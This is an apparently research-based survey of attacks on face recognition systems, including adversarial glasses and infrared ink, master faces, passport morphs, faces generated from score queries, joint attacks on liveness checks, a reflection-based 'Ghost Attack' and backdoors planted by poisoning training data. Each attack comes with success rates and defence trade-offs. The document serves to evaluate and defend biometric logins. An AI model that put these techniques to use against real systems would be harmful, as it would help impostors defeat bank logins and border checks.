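| Ink | The target network's scores | 79% | 52% |

These averages come from the paper's individual results. Its text gives 65% for dodging with ink, but that figure is the average for dodging and impersonation combined.

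The attack transferred much better between closely related networks. Glasses prepared using LightCNN dodged LightCNN-DVG, which builds on it, 82% to 85% of the time, depending on the dataset. They dodged ResNeSt, which has a different design, 27% to 39% of the time. A bank that fine-tunes a public network and keeps the result secret should therefore assume that attackers can do almost as well as if they had its weights.

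The score-based attack needs no related network, but its search tries up to about 8,000 pictures. No bank login allows that many attempts, though an attacker who can buy the same product, or query the same online service under another account, may well be able to make them there.

All these tests used identification without a threshold. An impersonation counted as a success if the target ranked first, however low the score, so these success rates don't apply to a login that requires a similarity of 0.40.

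### What changes in front of a camera

Physical attacks on face recognition networks began with Sharif and colleagues, who in 2016 used full knowledge of a network to calculate patterns that they put on the frames of glasses. In *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020) note that Sharif's team tried to make the frames inconspicuous, but that their many colours still look unusual.

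A pattern that works as a file often fails on a face. The printer can't reproduce every colour or sharp edge, the wearer puts the pattern on slightly askew, and brightness, distance and head position change from frame to frame. Shen and colleagues call the resulting drop in effect "perturbation loss". To reduce it, attackers simulate these conditions during the optimisation. If Tⱼ produces the picture that a camera would take under condition j, the attacker solves

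maximise (1/n) Σⱼ s(f(Tⱼ(x, δ)), t)

so that the pattern works on average over n conditions, not just in one ideal picture. Shen and colleagues did this for small paper stickers on the face, including errors in placing them, and report success rates about 50% higher than with a later version of the glasses. Their attacker also knew the network.

Xie and colleagues tested their ink on real faces, with randomly applied ink as a control. A person with ink or glasses moved his head by up to 30 degrees during a 35-second video. The table shows the share of about 350 frames in which the network failed to recognise him.

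| Network | Optimised ink | Optimised ink, no simulation of light | Printed glasses | Random ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt | 95% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| LightCNN | 83% | 19% | 55% | 29% |
| LightCNN-DVG | 80% | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| LightCNN-Rob | 71% | 50% | 79% | 50% |
| Average | 82% | 45% | 64% | 46% |

Almost any ink defeated ResNeSt, so its results are little help in judging the value of optimisation. On the other three networks, optimised ink did far better than random ink, but only when the researchers had simulated how skin reflects infrared light. Without that simulation, optimised ink did no better on average than random ink.

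The frames of one video resemble each other, so these percentages are rough. They also cover only dodging. For physical impersonation, the paper reports only that the probability assigned to the correct person fell, which doesn't show that the network identified the attacker as his target. The results are therefore more worrying for a watchlist, where an attacker needs to avoid recognition, than for a bank, where he needs to pass as a customer.

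People cannot see the ink, so a guard would not notice it. The researchers designed it for cameras that filter light at 850 nanometres, the wavelength Windows Hello uses. It barely changes the colour picture, so a system that also matched that picture would probably recognise the wearer. Other researchers have attacked ordinary colour cameras by projecting infrared light onto the face, but Shen and colleagues point out that a cheap infrared filter, which many cameras already have, stops this.

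### Master faces: one picture for many people

A master face is a picture that matches many enrolled people. The attacker needs no photo of any of them. The IBM researchers call it an artificial "wolf".

In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) searched for such faces with an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic portrait. The search starts with 22 random lists. A recognition network compares each of the 22 portraits with everybody in a dataset, and an evolutionary algorithm uses the average scores to choose the next 22 lists. After 1,000 rounds, the portrait with the best average is the master face. It typically matches 10 to 50 people of both sexes and of different ages and ethnic groups.

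Such a face could hardly exist if embeddings were spread evenly, because two random directions practically never reach a similarity of 0.40. The researchers' explanation is that embeddings crowd together in some areas, and that the search finds a spot in one of them. The geometry supports this. If n people all have similarity c to each other, the point in the middle of the group has a similarity to each of them of

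√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

For 50 people with c = 0.15, the middle point's similarity to each person is 0.41. The matcher would correctly tell any two of them apart, since 0.15 is far below the threshold, but it would accept the middle point as every one of them. With c = 0, the middle point can match at most six people.

The master faces fit the explanation. All eight in the main experiment were male, and women made up less than a quarter of the datasets used for the search. A search only among women produced female master faces. Several of the eight look like children or old people, who are rare in the training data and whom the networks probably tell apart less well.

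The next table gives results for one master face. The middle column shows the false match rate (FMR) for ordinary strangers, and the last column shows the share of people the master face matched. None of the people in the table were included in the search.

| Network | Photos | Ordinary FMR | Master face |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used in the search | Same collection | 3.3% | 34.7% |
| Same design, different training data | Same collection | 0.3% | 0.8% |
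| FaceNet | Same collection | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| DR-GAN | Same collection | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| ArcFace | Same collection | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| The one used in the search | Different collection, from mobile devices | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The master face is a serious attack against a known network, but it carries over poorly to other networks. In this case it failed even on the known network when the people came from a different collection. Nguyen and colleagues counted the tests in which any of their master faces matched more often than the ordinary false match rate. When the design, training data and collection of people all differed from those used in the search, this happened in 1 of 48 tests with faces made on one network and in none of 8 with faces made on two.

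These tests also used lax thresholds, set where the two error rates are equal, which gave ordinary strangers a false match rate of up to 14%. A bank would use a far stricter threshold, and the tests don't show how many people a master face would match at that threshold. A better network alone doesn't remove the problem. With a network trained on about 20 times as many pictures, the best master face matched only 8.1% of people, but that was still roughly 27 times the rate for ordinary strangers.

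The master faces still worked when printed or shown on a screen. The researchers used two cameras to photograph two of the faces on plain paper, photo paper and a laptop screen, then compared the photos with enrolled people. The match rate was above the ordinary rate of about 10% in 22 of 24 tests. The paper counts only 19 successes, apparently leaving out three tests where the difference was less than one percentage point. The highest match rate was 20.5%. None of the systems had a liveness check.

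Nazari and colleagues used nine pictures instead of one and had full access to the target network, FaceNet. Together, the nine matched 57% to 58.5% of the people in the test, compared with 44% for the best earlier set of nine. The researchers made all nine starting from a photo of one person, so the pictures look identical to a casual observer. An account that locks after three failed attempts would limit the attacker to three of the nine. A lock doesn't help in a search across many templates, because a single picture can match several people.

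### Morphs: one photo for two people

A morph is a blend of two faces that matches both people. Attackers use it to exploit trust in the enrolment photo. *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (Marriott, Romdhani and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual case. A person with a clean record applies for a passport and submits a morph of himself and an accomplice who can't travel under his own name. The clerk accepts the photo because it looks enough like the applicant, and the accomplice then travels on a genuine passport.

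At the border gate, the earlier checks have nothing false to find, because a live person is standing in front of a genuine camera and the picture contains one clear face. The gate's matcher correctly scores him as similar to the passport photo. The failure happened months earlier, when the passport office trusted a picture supplied by the applicant. The same could happen at a bank that lets customers upload their enrolment photos.

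With n = 2, the formula for master faces gives √((1 + c)/2). Even if two people's embeddings have zero similarity (c = 0), an embedding exactly in the middle would have a similarity of 0.71 to each. Real morphs do much worse, because the embedding of a blended picture rarely lies in the middle. Marriott and colleagues therefore compared two methods. One blends the lists of numbers from which an image generator would draw the two faces, and the other searches directly for a face whose embedding is close to both people's. They made morphs for 5,478 people, pairing each with the most similar of 50 random candidates, and counted a morph as a success only if it matched both people.

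| Matcher | FMR | FNMR | Blended morphs accepted | Morphs optimised on embeddings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.73% | 1.99% | 3.88% |
| 2019 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.25% | 2.96% | 2.34% |
| 2019, stricter threshold | 1 in 550,000 | 0.73% | 0.07% | 0.00% |

The newer matcher distinguished people better than the older one but accepted more of the blended morphs. Because it separates strangers so well, it can keep the false match rate at 1 in 100,000 with a lower threshold, and more morphs pass that threshold. If the operator instead raises the threshold until the rate of wrongful rejections (FNMR) equals the older matcher's, the newer matcher accepts almost none of the morphs. It then wrongly rejects about five more genuine attempts per 1,000 than it would at the lower threshold.

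The researchers compared each morph with the same photos they had used to make it. A real gate takes a new picture, which should lower the scores. But a criminal can choose his partner from more than 50 people and may find a closer match.

Detecting morphs by their appearance was much less successful at the time. Detectors look for inconsistent lighting, shifted facial landmarks or disturbed sensor noise. Marriott and colleagues cite tests by the American standards institute NIST on four kinds of high-quality morphs. With detectors set to flag 1% of genuine photos, the lowest miss rate was 88%. Printing and scanning a photo makes detection harder. Because these figures are from 2020, a buyer should ask for current results on morphing methods the detector was not trained on.

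The most direct remedy is for the passport office or bank to take the photo itself, so that the applicant cannot submit a prepared picture. If a bank does this through a phone app, it needs the same checks for fakes and injected images at enrolment as at login.

### Faces generated from 100 comparisons

Operators often limit score-based attacks by looking for long series of similar requests in which each picture slightly improves on the last. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025), the attacker avoids such series by planning all the comparisons in advance, so no request depends on the answer to an earlier one.

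The design rests on a property of embeddings. Faces that share a visible attribute, such as women's faces, fill a region that extends in many directions, and the researchers argue that it comes close to almost everybody, including men. If the region spans k of the d dimensions, the similarity between a random person's embedding and the closest point in the region is typically about

√(k/d)

With k = 100 and d = 512, this is 0.44, above the bank's threshold. For a given man, there is therefore probably a possible woman's face that the matcher would accept as his. To find it, the attacker has the service compare a photo of the man with 100 prepared faces. From the 100 scores, the attacker works out roughly where the man's embedding lies relative to the region. An image generator then produces a face for the point in the region closest to that embedding.

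The researchers tried this on Amazon's face comparison service. An attempt succeeded if the service matched the generated face to the target and the face showed the chosen sex or ethnic group. The ranges in the table cover different attributes.

| Photos of targets | Method | Default threshold (0.80) | Threshold for police use (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | Transfer only | 24–48% | 2–7% |
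| | 100 comparisons | 86–91% | 5–6% |
| FairFace, a demographically balanced collection | Transfer only | 0–0.01% | 0% |
| | 100 comparisons | 91–94% | 12–14% |
| 500 celebrities | Transfer only | 22–63% | 1–7% |
| | 100 comparisons | 92–99% | 9–41% |

With a different image generator, the success rate at the default threshold was lower (67% to 84%). On the Chinese company Tencent's service, the comparisons didn't always help. For targets from Labeled Faces in the Wild and generated faces with the attribute "white", transfer alone succeeded 92% of the time, while the attack with comparisons succeeded 82% of the time.

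It is less clear how well a generated face matches a new photo of the same target. The paper reports a second test on other pictures of the 500 celebrities, but the results of the two tests are identical in every figure, which suggests a copying error. A test on dating apps is some evidence that the faces match new pictures. The researchers generated faces from their own selfies, used them as profile pictures and passed the live verification on Bumble, Badoo and, less reliably, Tinder. Only the profile picture was fake, so this attack, like a morph, exploits trust in an uploaded photo.

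The attack has several consequences for limits on queries:

- A limit on failed logins is irrelevant, because the attacker never tries to log in while he collects scores. He can use his own account with the same comparison service.
- A limit should count comparisons and not requests. The researchers sent all 100 comparisons for a target as a single request.
- The preparation is easier to notice. The attacker first needs the scores of the prepared faces against each other, up to 10,000 comparisons, although he needs them only once for each service.

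If the service returned only "accept" or "reject", the attacker would not get the scores this attack uses. Kim and colleagues object that European law gives people a right to an explanation, which services usually provide through confidence scores. That is a weak reason to give every caller precise scores, since an operator can probably explain a decision in other ways. Kim and colleagues also suggest adding noise to the scores, but this would make the service less accurate.

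### What the defences cost

Defending the matcher usually makes it reject more genuine people. Tests of a defence are most informative when the attacker knew about the defence and adapted to it. The table compares the published results on both points.

| Defence | Genuine people or photos rejected | Attack results with the defence | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 48–87% at an FMR of 0.1% | 0% with 100 comparisons, up to 12% by transfer | No |
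| Network with a guarantee against small changes | 16% at an FMR of 0.1% | 76–91% with 100 comparisons | No need |
| Network trained for a higher threshold | Not reported with the attack results | 2.5–16% with 100 comparisons | No |
| Stricter threshold against morphs | 0.73% instead of 0.25% | 0.07% of blended morphs accepted instead of 2.96% | No |
| Morph detector (2020) | 1% | At least 88% of morphs missed | No |
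| Two networks that must agree | At most the sum of both networks' rates | One master face fooled two networks, tested separately | Yes |

Adversarial training has a perfect result in the third column only because its result in the second is so poor. Kim and colleagues tested four hardened networks, and even the best rejected almost half of all genuine pairs. When they lowered the thresholds to maximize each network's overall accuracy, the networks still rejected 12% to 40% of genuine pairs, and transfer attacks succeeded in 4% to 83% of cases. The fairly small training set may explain part of the networks' poor accuracy. The researchers suspect that the 100 comparisons failed because hardened networks produce scores on a different scale from the attacker's own network. An attacker who knew this could prepare the attack on a hardened network, but they didn't test this.

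The guarantee in the second row is mathematically sound, but it covers only small changes to an existing picture, so it doesn't apply to a newly generated face.

In theory, a higher threshold makes the attack harder, because the attacker needs at least k = dτ² comparisons to reach a threshold of τ. Doubling the threshold quadruples this minimum, which is about 82 for τ = 0.40 and about 184 for τ = 0.60. Raising the threshold of an existing network would reject too many genuine people, so Kim and colleagues trained a new network that pulls pictures of the same person closer together. Its threshold is between 0.3 and 0.4 instead of about 0.2, and the share of generated faces that matched fell from at least 97% to at most 16%. By the formula, however, 100 comparisons should still have been enough. The attack may have failed partly because the network's scores were unfamiliar, and an attacker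 could adapt to those.

Of these defences, requiring two networks to agree inconveniences genuine users least. A gate that required both matchers in the morph study to accept would wrongly reject between 0.73% and 0.98% of genuine people. Attacks transfer poorly between unrelated networks, which suggests that this defence would stop many attackers who prepared for only one. To test an attack on both, Nguyen and colleagues made a master face using two networks and one dataset. It matched 30% of people on the first network and 28% on the second, nearly as many as master faces made for each network alone. They didn't report how many people it matched on both at once, which is the figure needed to judge a system that requires both to agree. When the two networks came with different datasets, the search for a master face usually succeeded on only one network.

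Checking the input before recognition leaves the network unchanged. Kilany and Mahfouz divide these checks into detectors that flag altered pictures and filters that try to remove the alteration. Some filters clean only flagged pictures, because cleaning every picture would cause more wrongful rejections. Against master faces, Nguyen and colleagues suggest detectors for computer-generated images, but warn that these work poorly on images from generators they were not trained on. An attacker who has the detector can also include its output in the optimisation to search for a picture that passes both the detector and the matcher.

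## Combining the checks: attacks that pass several components at once

To log in as the bank's customer, an attacker has to get past the detector, the liveness check and the matcher with the same picture or video. Most of the attacks described so far aim at one of these components, and many would fail at another. This gives a pipeline some unplanned protection, but an attacker can remove much of it by designing the picture or video to pass several components at once.

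### Why an attack on the matcher can fail at the detector

To move his embedding a long way, an attacker has to change a large part of his face, or a small part of it strongly. Either change can make the detector less likely to find a face. If it finds none, the matcher receives nothing, so patterned glasses that would have passed the matcher are useless. The liveness check (PAD) adds a similar obstacle, since a printed pattern on the skin has the texture of paper.

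In *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023) attacked a system made up of the detector MTCNN and one feature extractor, using software to add patterned glasses to photos. They measured how much the glasses interfered with face detection, then optimised the pattern to remove that effect and fool the matcher as well. For the first of five people, the detector's average face probability was 0.83 for clean photos and 0.54 with large glasses that had an ordinary pattern. With the optimised pattern it was 0.87, higher than without glasses, and the matcher accepted the photos as the chosen target.

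The optimisation minimises a weighted sum of two losses, numbers that measure how far the attacker still is from each of his aims:

L = α L_det + L_match

For impersonation, L_det measures how far the face probability falls short where the detector found the face in the clean photo. L_match is the distance between the altered photo's embedding and the target's. The weight α sets how much L_det counts relative to L_match. The researchers made three attacks from the same sum by redefining the two losses. The table gives the detector's face probability, averaged over the five people.

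| Attack | Clean photo | Ordinary pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation with a detectable face (large glasses) | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Dodging with a detectable face (large glasses) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Dodging with an undetectable face (thin glasses) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

An attacker trying to avoid recognition needs to keep his face detectable only if the system raises an alarm when it finds no face. Without that alarm, he succeeds if any one component fails, so attacking both the detector and the matcher gives him a second chance. A chain of components therefore helps a watchlist much less than it helps a login. If the detector finds 80% of disguised faces and the matcher recognises half of those, the watchlist catches 40% of disguised faces.

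The linear model used earlier for the matcher shows why one pattern can satisfy two networks. If the two networks' weights are unrelated and equally strong, a change that follows their sum raises each score by 1/√2, or about 71%, as much as a change of the same size aimed at that score alone. To get the full effect on both, the attacker needs a change about 1.4 times as large. For k networks the factor is √k, so the attacker would only have to double the change for four networks that judge the same pixels. Real networks can have conflicting weights, which requires a larger change.

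Attacks that Singh and colleagues prepared for only one component always fooled that component, but fooled the whole system less than half the time. Their joint attacks always succeeded, except that impersonation worked only 67% of the time for one of the five people. Singh and colleagues report that the detector found the face in every impersonation photo and that the matcher was always fooled, which doesn't fit the 67%. The detection probability for this person varied widely, so the detector probably missed some of the photos.

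The test was small, covering five people, one detector and one extractor, and its conditions favoured the attacker, who used digital images and had full access to both networks. It shows that the conflict between detection and matching isn't a reliable defence, but it doesn't show how often an attacker wearing real glasses would beat a system he doesn't know.

### What two checks in series add up to

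Suppose 10% of an attacker's fakes pass PAD and 60% pass the matcher. The login requires both. If the two results are independent, the share that passes both is 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%. In general, with p and q as the two pass rates, it can lie anywhere in the range

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

which here runs from 0% to 10%.

| How the results overlap | Fakes that pass both | At least one success in five independent attempts |
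|---|---|---|
| No fake that passes PAD also passes the matcher | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 6% | 27% |
| Every fake that passes PAD also passes the matcher | 10% | 41% |

With a correlation of ρ between the two results, the share is

P(both) = pq + ρ √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

so a correlation of only 0.2 raises it from 6% to about 9%. The conflict between components is a negative correlation, and joint optimisation tries to make it positive.

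The last column of the table also depends on what the attacker changes between attempts. If 6% of fakes always work and the rest never do, five attempts with the same fake succeed 6% of the time, not 27%. The 27% figure applies to an attacker who changes something relevant each time, such as the print or the lighting. A limit on failed logins helps in that case but leaves the first-attempt rate unchanged.

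Micheletto, Marcialis and colleagues (2021), in *Fingerprint recognition with embedded software-based presentation attacks detection*, tested the independence assumption on fingerprints. They multiplied the pass rates of PAD and the matcher and compared the products with measured results for the algorithms entered in two international competitions. The predicted share of fakes that passed both checks was wrong by 0.03 to 0.19 percentage points on average. The smallest errors came from tests in which PAD let through only 1% of fakes, so the share that passed both could not exceed 1%. The results still support multiplying the pass rates for ordinary fakes, at least on fingerprints, but they don't cover fakes prepared to pass both checks.

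PAD also rejects some genuine users at every setting. If the matcher wrongly rejects 1% of them and PAD another 5%, the two together reject about 6%, assuming their errors are independent. Micheletto and colleagues found the strictest PAD setting worthwhile only if more than half of all impostors use fakes rather than their own fingers, which the matcher usually rejects. For a bank, past attack rates are a weak basis for this choice, because attackers can switch to fakes once they learn that fakes work.

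### Preparing one picture for the matcher and PAD

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*, studied the attacker whom the independence calculation leaves out. They started with photos of prints and screens, which PAD should reject, and changed each colour value by at most 10 on a 0–255 scale. The altered photo had to both match a chosen victim and look live. The attacker prepared it using their own recognition and PAD networks, then tried it on other networks.

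The table shows how often the pictures fooled both the matcher and a PAD network that the attacker did not have. The middle column gives the best result among eight earlier attacks, which ignored PAD.

| Attacker's recognition network | Best attack on the matcher alone | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 2.5% | 14.7% |
| FaceNet | 1.4% | 36.6% |
| MobileFace | 1.4% | 37.2% |
| MobileFace, different photo collection | 6.0% | 60.8% |

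Adding the two losses, as Singh and colleagues did, succeeded here in only 9.2% of cases with MobileFace. The two losses often require opposite changes to the same pixel, which partly cancel. The attack therefore included a term that steers the search towards pictures where the losses conflict less, which raised the success rate from 22.6% to 37.2%. Most of the remaining gain came from moving the picture away from the general characteristics of fakes, so that the attack relied less on the weaknesses of one PAD network.

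Some of the paper's joint rates appear to be averages that include the attacker's own recognition network, which the attack nearly always fools. The MobileFace attack fooled the three other recognition networks in 41% to 45% of cases, but its joint rate with the PAD network the attacker knew was 56%. A joint rate can't exceed the rate for either component, and the figures fit closely if the joint rate is an average over all four recognition networks. In that case, an attacker who knew neither of the target's networks would succeed about 26% of the time (43% for recognition × 61% for PAD), not 37%. That is still far above the 1.4% for attacks that ignore PAD.

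The attack has limited use against a remote login because it needs control over individual pixels. An attacker who can inject altered files could instead inject a genuine video of the victim, which would pass both PAD and the matcher without any optimisation. The comparison also favours the joint attack because every picture starts as a fake that PAD should catch, whereas an altered selfie of the attacker might pass PAD far more often.

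A physical attack must still work after a camera captures the image. In *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain* (2019), researchers presented optimised images to a phone camera, and the images passed face detection, recognition and PAD together. They found this difficult because the attack must remove the traces of copying already in the image and allow for new ones added when the camera photographs it again. An attacker who presents a fake to a sealed terminal faces the same problem.

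### The Ghost Attack: a reflection over a face

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, presented a physical attack that needs no optimisation on a network. A sheet of glass stands at an angle between the attacker and the camera and reflects a screen that shows the target's face. The camera sees the attacker through the glass with the target's face on top of his. The method comes from a theatre illusion of the nineteenth century called Pepper's Ghost. If R is the share of light that the glass reflects, the camera receives

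I = (1 − R) I_attacker + R I_target

R was about 9% in the experiment, so the target's face is faint unless the screen is much brighter than the attacker. The result resembles a morph, but the two faces blend optically before the camera takes the picture.

The researchers recorded 100 videos, each with a different person as the attacker, and sampled 8,482 frames from them. They tested five recognition networks, three PAD networks and four morph detectors. The next table shows the matching results. A video counts as accepted if at least one of its frames matches somebody other than the attacker.

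| Network | Frames accepted, FMR 5% | Videos accepted, FMR 5% | Frames matching the target, FMR 5% | Frames accepted, FMR 1% | Videos accepted, FMR 1% | Frames matching the target, FMR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 32.75% | 99% | 6.73% | 13.67% | 81% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 26.70% | 93% | 6.07% | 2.84% | 19% | 2.84% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 27% | 9.30% | 7.26% | 27% | 7.26% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 27% | 8.35% | 5.52% | 22% | 5.52% |
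| MagFace | 0.55% | 9% | 0.47% | 0.04% | 2% | 0% |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka report the acceptance rates as IAPAR, with a maximum of 32.75%. That term normally refers to the whole system, but these figures come from the matcher alone, so they don't account for attacks that PAD might have stopped. Most of the ArcFace matches were to a third person, neither the attacker nor the target. The reflection may have contributed little to these matches, because at a false match rate (FMR) of 5%, a search across the 98 other people would return a false match for almost any picture if the comparisons are independent.

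An attack on a bank login succeeds only if the face matches the target, and counting only those matches changes the ranking of the networks. At a false match rate (FMR) of 5%, ArcFace matched the target in 6.73% of frames, barely more than it would for an ordinary stranger, and at an FMR of 1% it never did. At an FMR of 1%, buffalo_l matched the target in 7.26% of frames, about seven times the rate for a stranger. MagFace resisted the attack best, but it also rejected 14.81% of the genuine pictures.

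The PAD results are weaker evidence. The researchers used faces on a laptop screen instead of live attackers, partly to make the experiment easier to repeat. The three PAD networks accepted 90% to 95% of these screen images as live without an added reflection and 80% to 96% with a strong one, and the rate fell for two of the three. The researchers expect the same conclusions with live people, but this is doubtful for PAD because a network that correctly recognised the laptop screen would have rejected every picture in the test.

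The morph detectors missed 16% to 61% of the attack frames when set to flag 3% of genuine pictures. Fitzsimmons and Czajka measured each of the three defences separately and give no rate for frames that pass all three, though they conclude that the attack defeats them all at once. With buffalo_l at an FMR of 1%, the range given earlier puts the rate for passing all three between 0% and 7.26%.

### Counting frames or counting videos

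The gap between the frame and video columns shows how much the attacker's success depends on the rule for turning many frames into one decision. With buffalo_l at an FMR of 1%, a system that judged one random frame would accept the attacker about 7% of the time, while one that accepted the video if any single frame matched would do so 27% of the time. The second rule would also accept a stranger without any equipment more often, so an FMR measured on single pictures understates the risk for a system that uses it.

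Only 27 videos contained an accepted frame, and in those about a quarter of the frames matched on average. If each of the roughly 85 frames sampled per video had an independent 7.26% chance of acceptance, nearly every video would have contained one. The attack therefore works repeatedly for some pairs of people and not at all for most others. The videos also vary the strength of the reflection, so an attacker who used only the most effective strength would probably get more frames accepted.

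The opposite rule rejects a whole session because of one bad frame. The system in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* analyses about 15 frames per second and fails the session after a single high-confidence sign of a deepfake. It also requires the user to complete every challenge in time. If the 75 frames in a five-second session were independent, a detector that caught only 10% of fake frames would catch at least one in practically every attack. But a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would also reject about 7% of genuine users, which is a good reason to let only high-confidence signs fail a session. Frames in a session resemble each other, so the rule catches fewer attacks and rejects fewer genuine users than this calculation suggests.

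### When one face is live and another matches

The calculations so far assume that PAD and the matcher check the same face. If they don't, an attacker can pass both without fooling either. For example, if a photo of the customer hangs on the wall behind him, PAD can correctly classify his own face as live while the matcher correctly matches the photo to the customer.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps*, found this gap in widely used products. They studied apps that take the picture on the user's phone and compare it on a server. The attacker passes the liveness check on a phone he controls, then sends the server a photo of somebody else for matching. In May 2021, 8 of 12 representative apps were vulnerable, including some with billions of downloads. Developers had fixed all the reported flaws by the time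 the paper appeared, though WeChat needed three rounds because the researchers bypassed its earlier fixes.

A better liveness network on the phone would not have fixed the vulnerability. The researchers mainly recommend that the server itself check that the data are consistent, rather than rely on results from the phone. About half of the tested apps had no mechanism for this. One flaw can also affect many apps, because 95% of the 2,213 apps in which Zhang and colleagues detected face verification used at least one of 14 ready-made software packages.

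*Living a Lie* (2024) found security problems in more than half of 18 such packages, mostly related to the liveness check. About 40% of 802 apps that used the packages were affected. The attacks were cheap and needed no deepfakes. Together, the two studies suggest that a designer should examine how results pass between components before paying for a more accurate network.

An attacker can also exploit the gap without tampering with anything. Suppose a system accepts a session if at least one frame passes PAD and at least one frame, possibly a different one, passes the matcher. The attacker can look into the camera for a few seconds and then hold up the customer's portrait. The liveness result comes from the early frames and the match from the later ones. Requiring both components to pass the same face in the same frame stops this simple version of the attack.

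### When a second check adds security

A second network that judges the same pixels is the easiest check to add, but its benefit varies. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, pictures prepared with MobileFace passed the attacker's own PAD network 97% of the time and an unfamiliar one 61% of the time. For pictures prepared with IR152, the rates were 70% and 18%. An unfamiliar network can therefore stop many attacks, but it helps less if the attacker obtains it and includes it in the optimisation.

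It is harder to fool two checks with one picture when they use different sensors. The Red Bleed display fooled only the infrared camera, so once Windows also used the colour camera, the attacker needed a fake that worked on both. Two checks that look for the texture of paper have the same weakness, even if different companies supply them.

The Ghost Attack shows why both checks also need to examine the same person. With a live attacker behind the glass, a depth sensor might correctly measure his real face and report a live person, while the matcher uses the target's reflected face. The two checks would then examine different people at the same moment. Fitzsimmons and Czajka did not test a dedicated depth sensor. Matching the user's identity in both colour and infrared should be a stronger defence, because an ordinary screen emits almost no infrared light and the infrared camera would capture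 mainly the attacker.

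## Protecting trained models and stored templates

Most of the attacks described so far reach the system through the picture at login. But the pipeline also depends on things other people prepared before the bank's customer looks into her phone: the pictures used to train its networks, the network files its developers downloaded or bought, the template from her enrolment, and every later update to that template. If an attacker has altered any of these, the system can accept the wrong person even when every component works normally at login.

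### Backdoors in trained networks

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add a trigger, the pattern that will later activate the backdoor, to a small share of the training pictures, usually with false labels. The network then learns to respond to the trigger along with its normal task. This method requires access only to the training data.

Poisoning a very small share of the training pictures can be enough to plant a backdoor. When Le Roux and colleagues poisoned one picture in 2,000, an extractor still learned the backdoor, but it did not when they poisoned one in 10,000. This was probably because the network trained on batches of 1,024 pictures, and about nine in ten batches contained no poisoned picture.

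Ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor. One clean detector scored 97.8% on a standard measure of precision, and its backdoored versions scored 97.9% to 98.7%. One liveness network had an error rate of 2.8% when clean and 2.0% to 3.4% with a backdoor, but the backdoored versions accepted practically every fake that carried the trigger.

The main scenario in the study needs an insider, who enrols while wearing the trigger. Anybody who later wears the same trigger can log in as the insider. This is little use against an ordinary bank customer, but it could let a whole group into a building under one employee's identity. Versions that need no insider, in which the trigger matches people who enrolled normally, succeeded at most 15.2% of the time, even when tested on the extractor alone.

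Le Roux and colleagues built their 20 pipelines from two detectors, two liveness networks and five extractors. They measured how often an attack survived all the stages:

survival rate = share detected × share passed as live × share matched

The formula counts detection and liveness only once, so it describes an attacker's login after the insider has enrolled. The table gives the highest rates for one of the pipelines. The triggers were a patch, a pair of glasses, or a faint pattern of stripes.

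| Network with the backdoor | Effect of the trigger | Patch or glasses | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Turns the landmarks by 30 degrees | 29% | 93% |
| Detector | Finds a face where there is none | 58% | 72% |
| Liveness check | Passes a fake as live | 53% | 83% |
| Extractor | Matches different people | 20% | 71% |

Backdooring the extractor with a patch as the trigger gave the attacker the lowest success rate, even though the extractor is the obvious target. The clean liveness check stopped about 80% of the faces with a patch before they reached the extractor. The backdoor matched 98% of the pairs that did reach it.

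### How a backdoored detector defeats a sound matcher

In the first attack in the table, the detector finds the real face but returns false landmarks when the trigger is present, so alignment rotates the face by the wrong angle. The extractor was trained on upright faces and can't interpret misaligned ones well, so it gives different people similar embeddings. The embeddings of unrecognisable faces cluster in a similar way. The insider's template came from an equally misaligned picture, so the matcher correctly reports that the two embeddings are similar.

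The results with a patch support this explanation. An untouched extractor matched 82% of pairs of different people when used with the backdoored detector, but only 3% when used with a sound detector and a patch of similar size.

The 93% for stripes is weaker evidence of the backdoor's effect, because stripes also cause errors in models without one. They made a clean extractor match about 90% of pairs of different people, and 79% of striped faces passed a clean liveness check. Together with a detection rate of 94%, these figures suggest that striped faces would get through a pipeline with no backdoor roughly 67% of the time. The estimate is rough because the 90% comes from pictures of fakes and the 79% from pictures of live people.

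When the detector mistakes a pattern for a face, it puts a box around the pattern, and the extractor computes an embedding of it. If the insider enrolled with the same pattern, the two crops look alike.

The invented faces also worked when printed. Le Roux and colleagues held the printed pattern in front of a webcam, and over 95% of attempts made it through the whole pipeline. The turned landmarks were less reliable and flickered between the right and wrong positions.

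An attack using a backdoored extractor, with an ordinary sticky note as the trigger, succeeded about 70% of the time when ten people tried it on the same day. The rate fell to about 20% when the researchers compared pictures from different days, probably because the lighting had changed. The lower figure is more relevant to a real system, where people rarely enrol and log in on the same day.

### Defences against backdoors

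Le Roux and colleagues recommend training extractors on many people and limiting the number of pictures of each person. The limit makes it harder for one poisoned identity to reach the share of the data that a backdoor needs. For liveness networks, they recommend backdoor defences developed for other classifiers.

They also tested their own defence, based on the observation that a network learns a trigger faster than it learns real faces. Early in training, the software removes the ten identities that the network learned fastest, one every 500 batches. In all five extractor designs, this removed the poisoned identity and nine harmless ones, and the finished networks performed about as well as normal ones. The defence helps only those who train their own extractor, and an attacker who knew about it could look for a trigger that is slower to learn.

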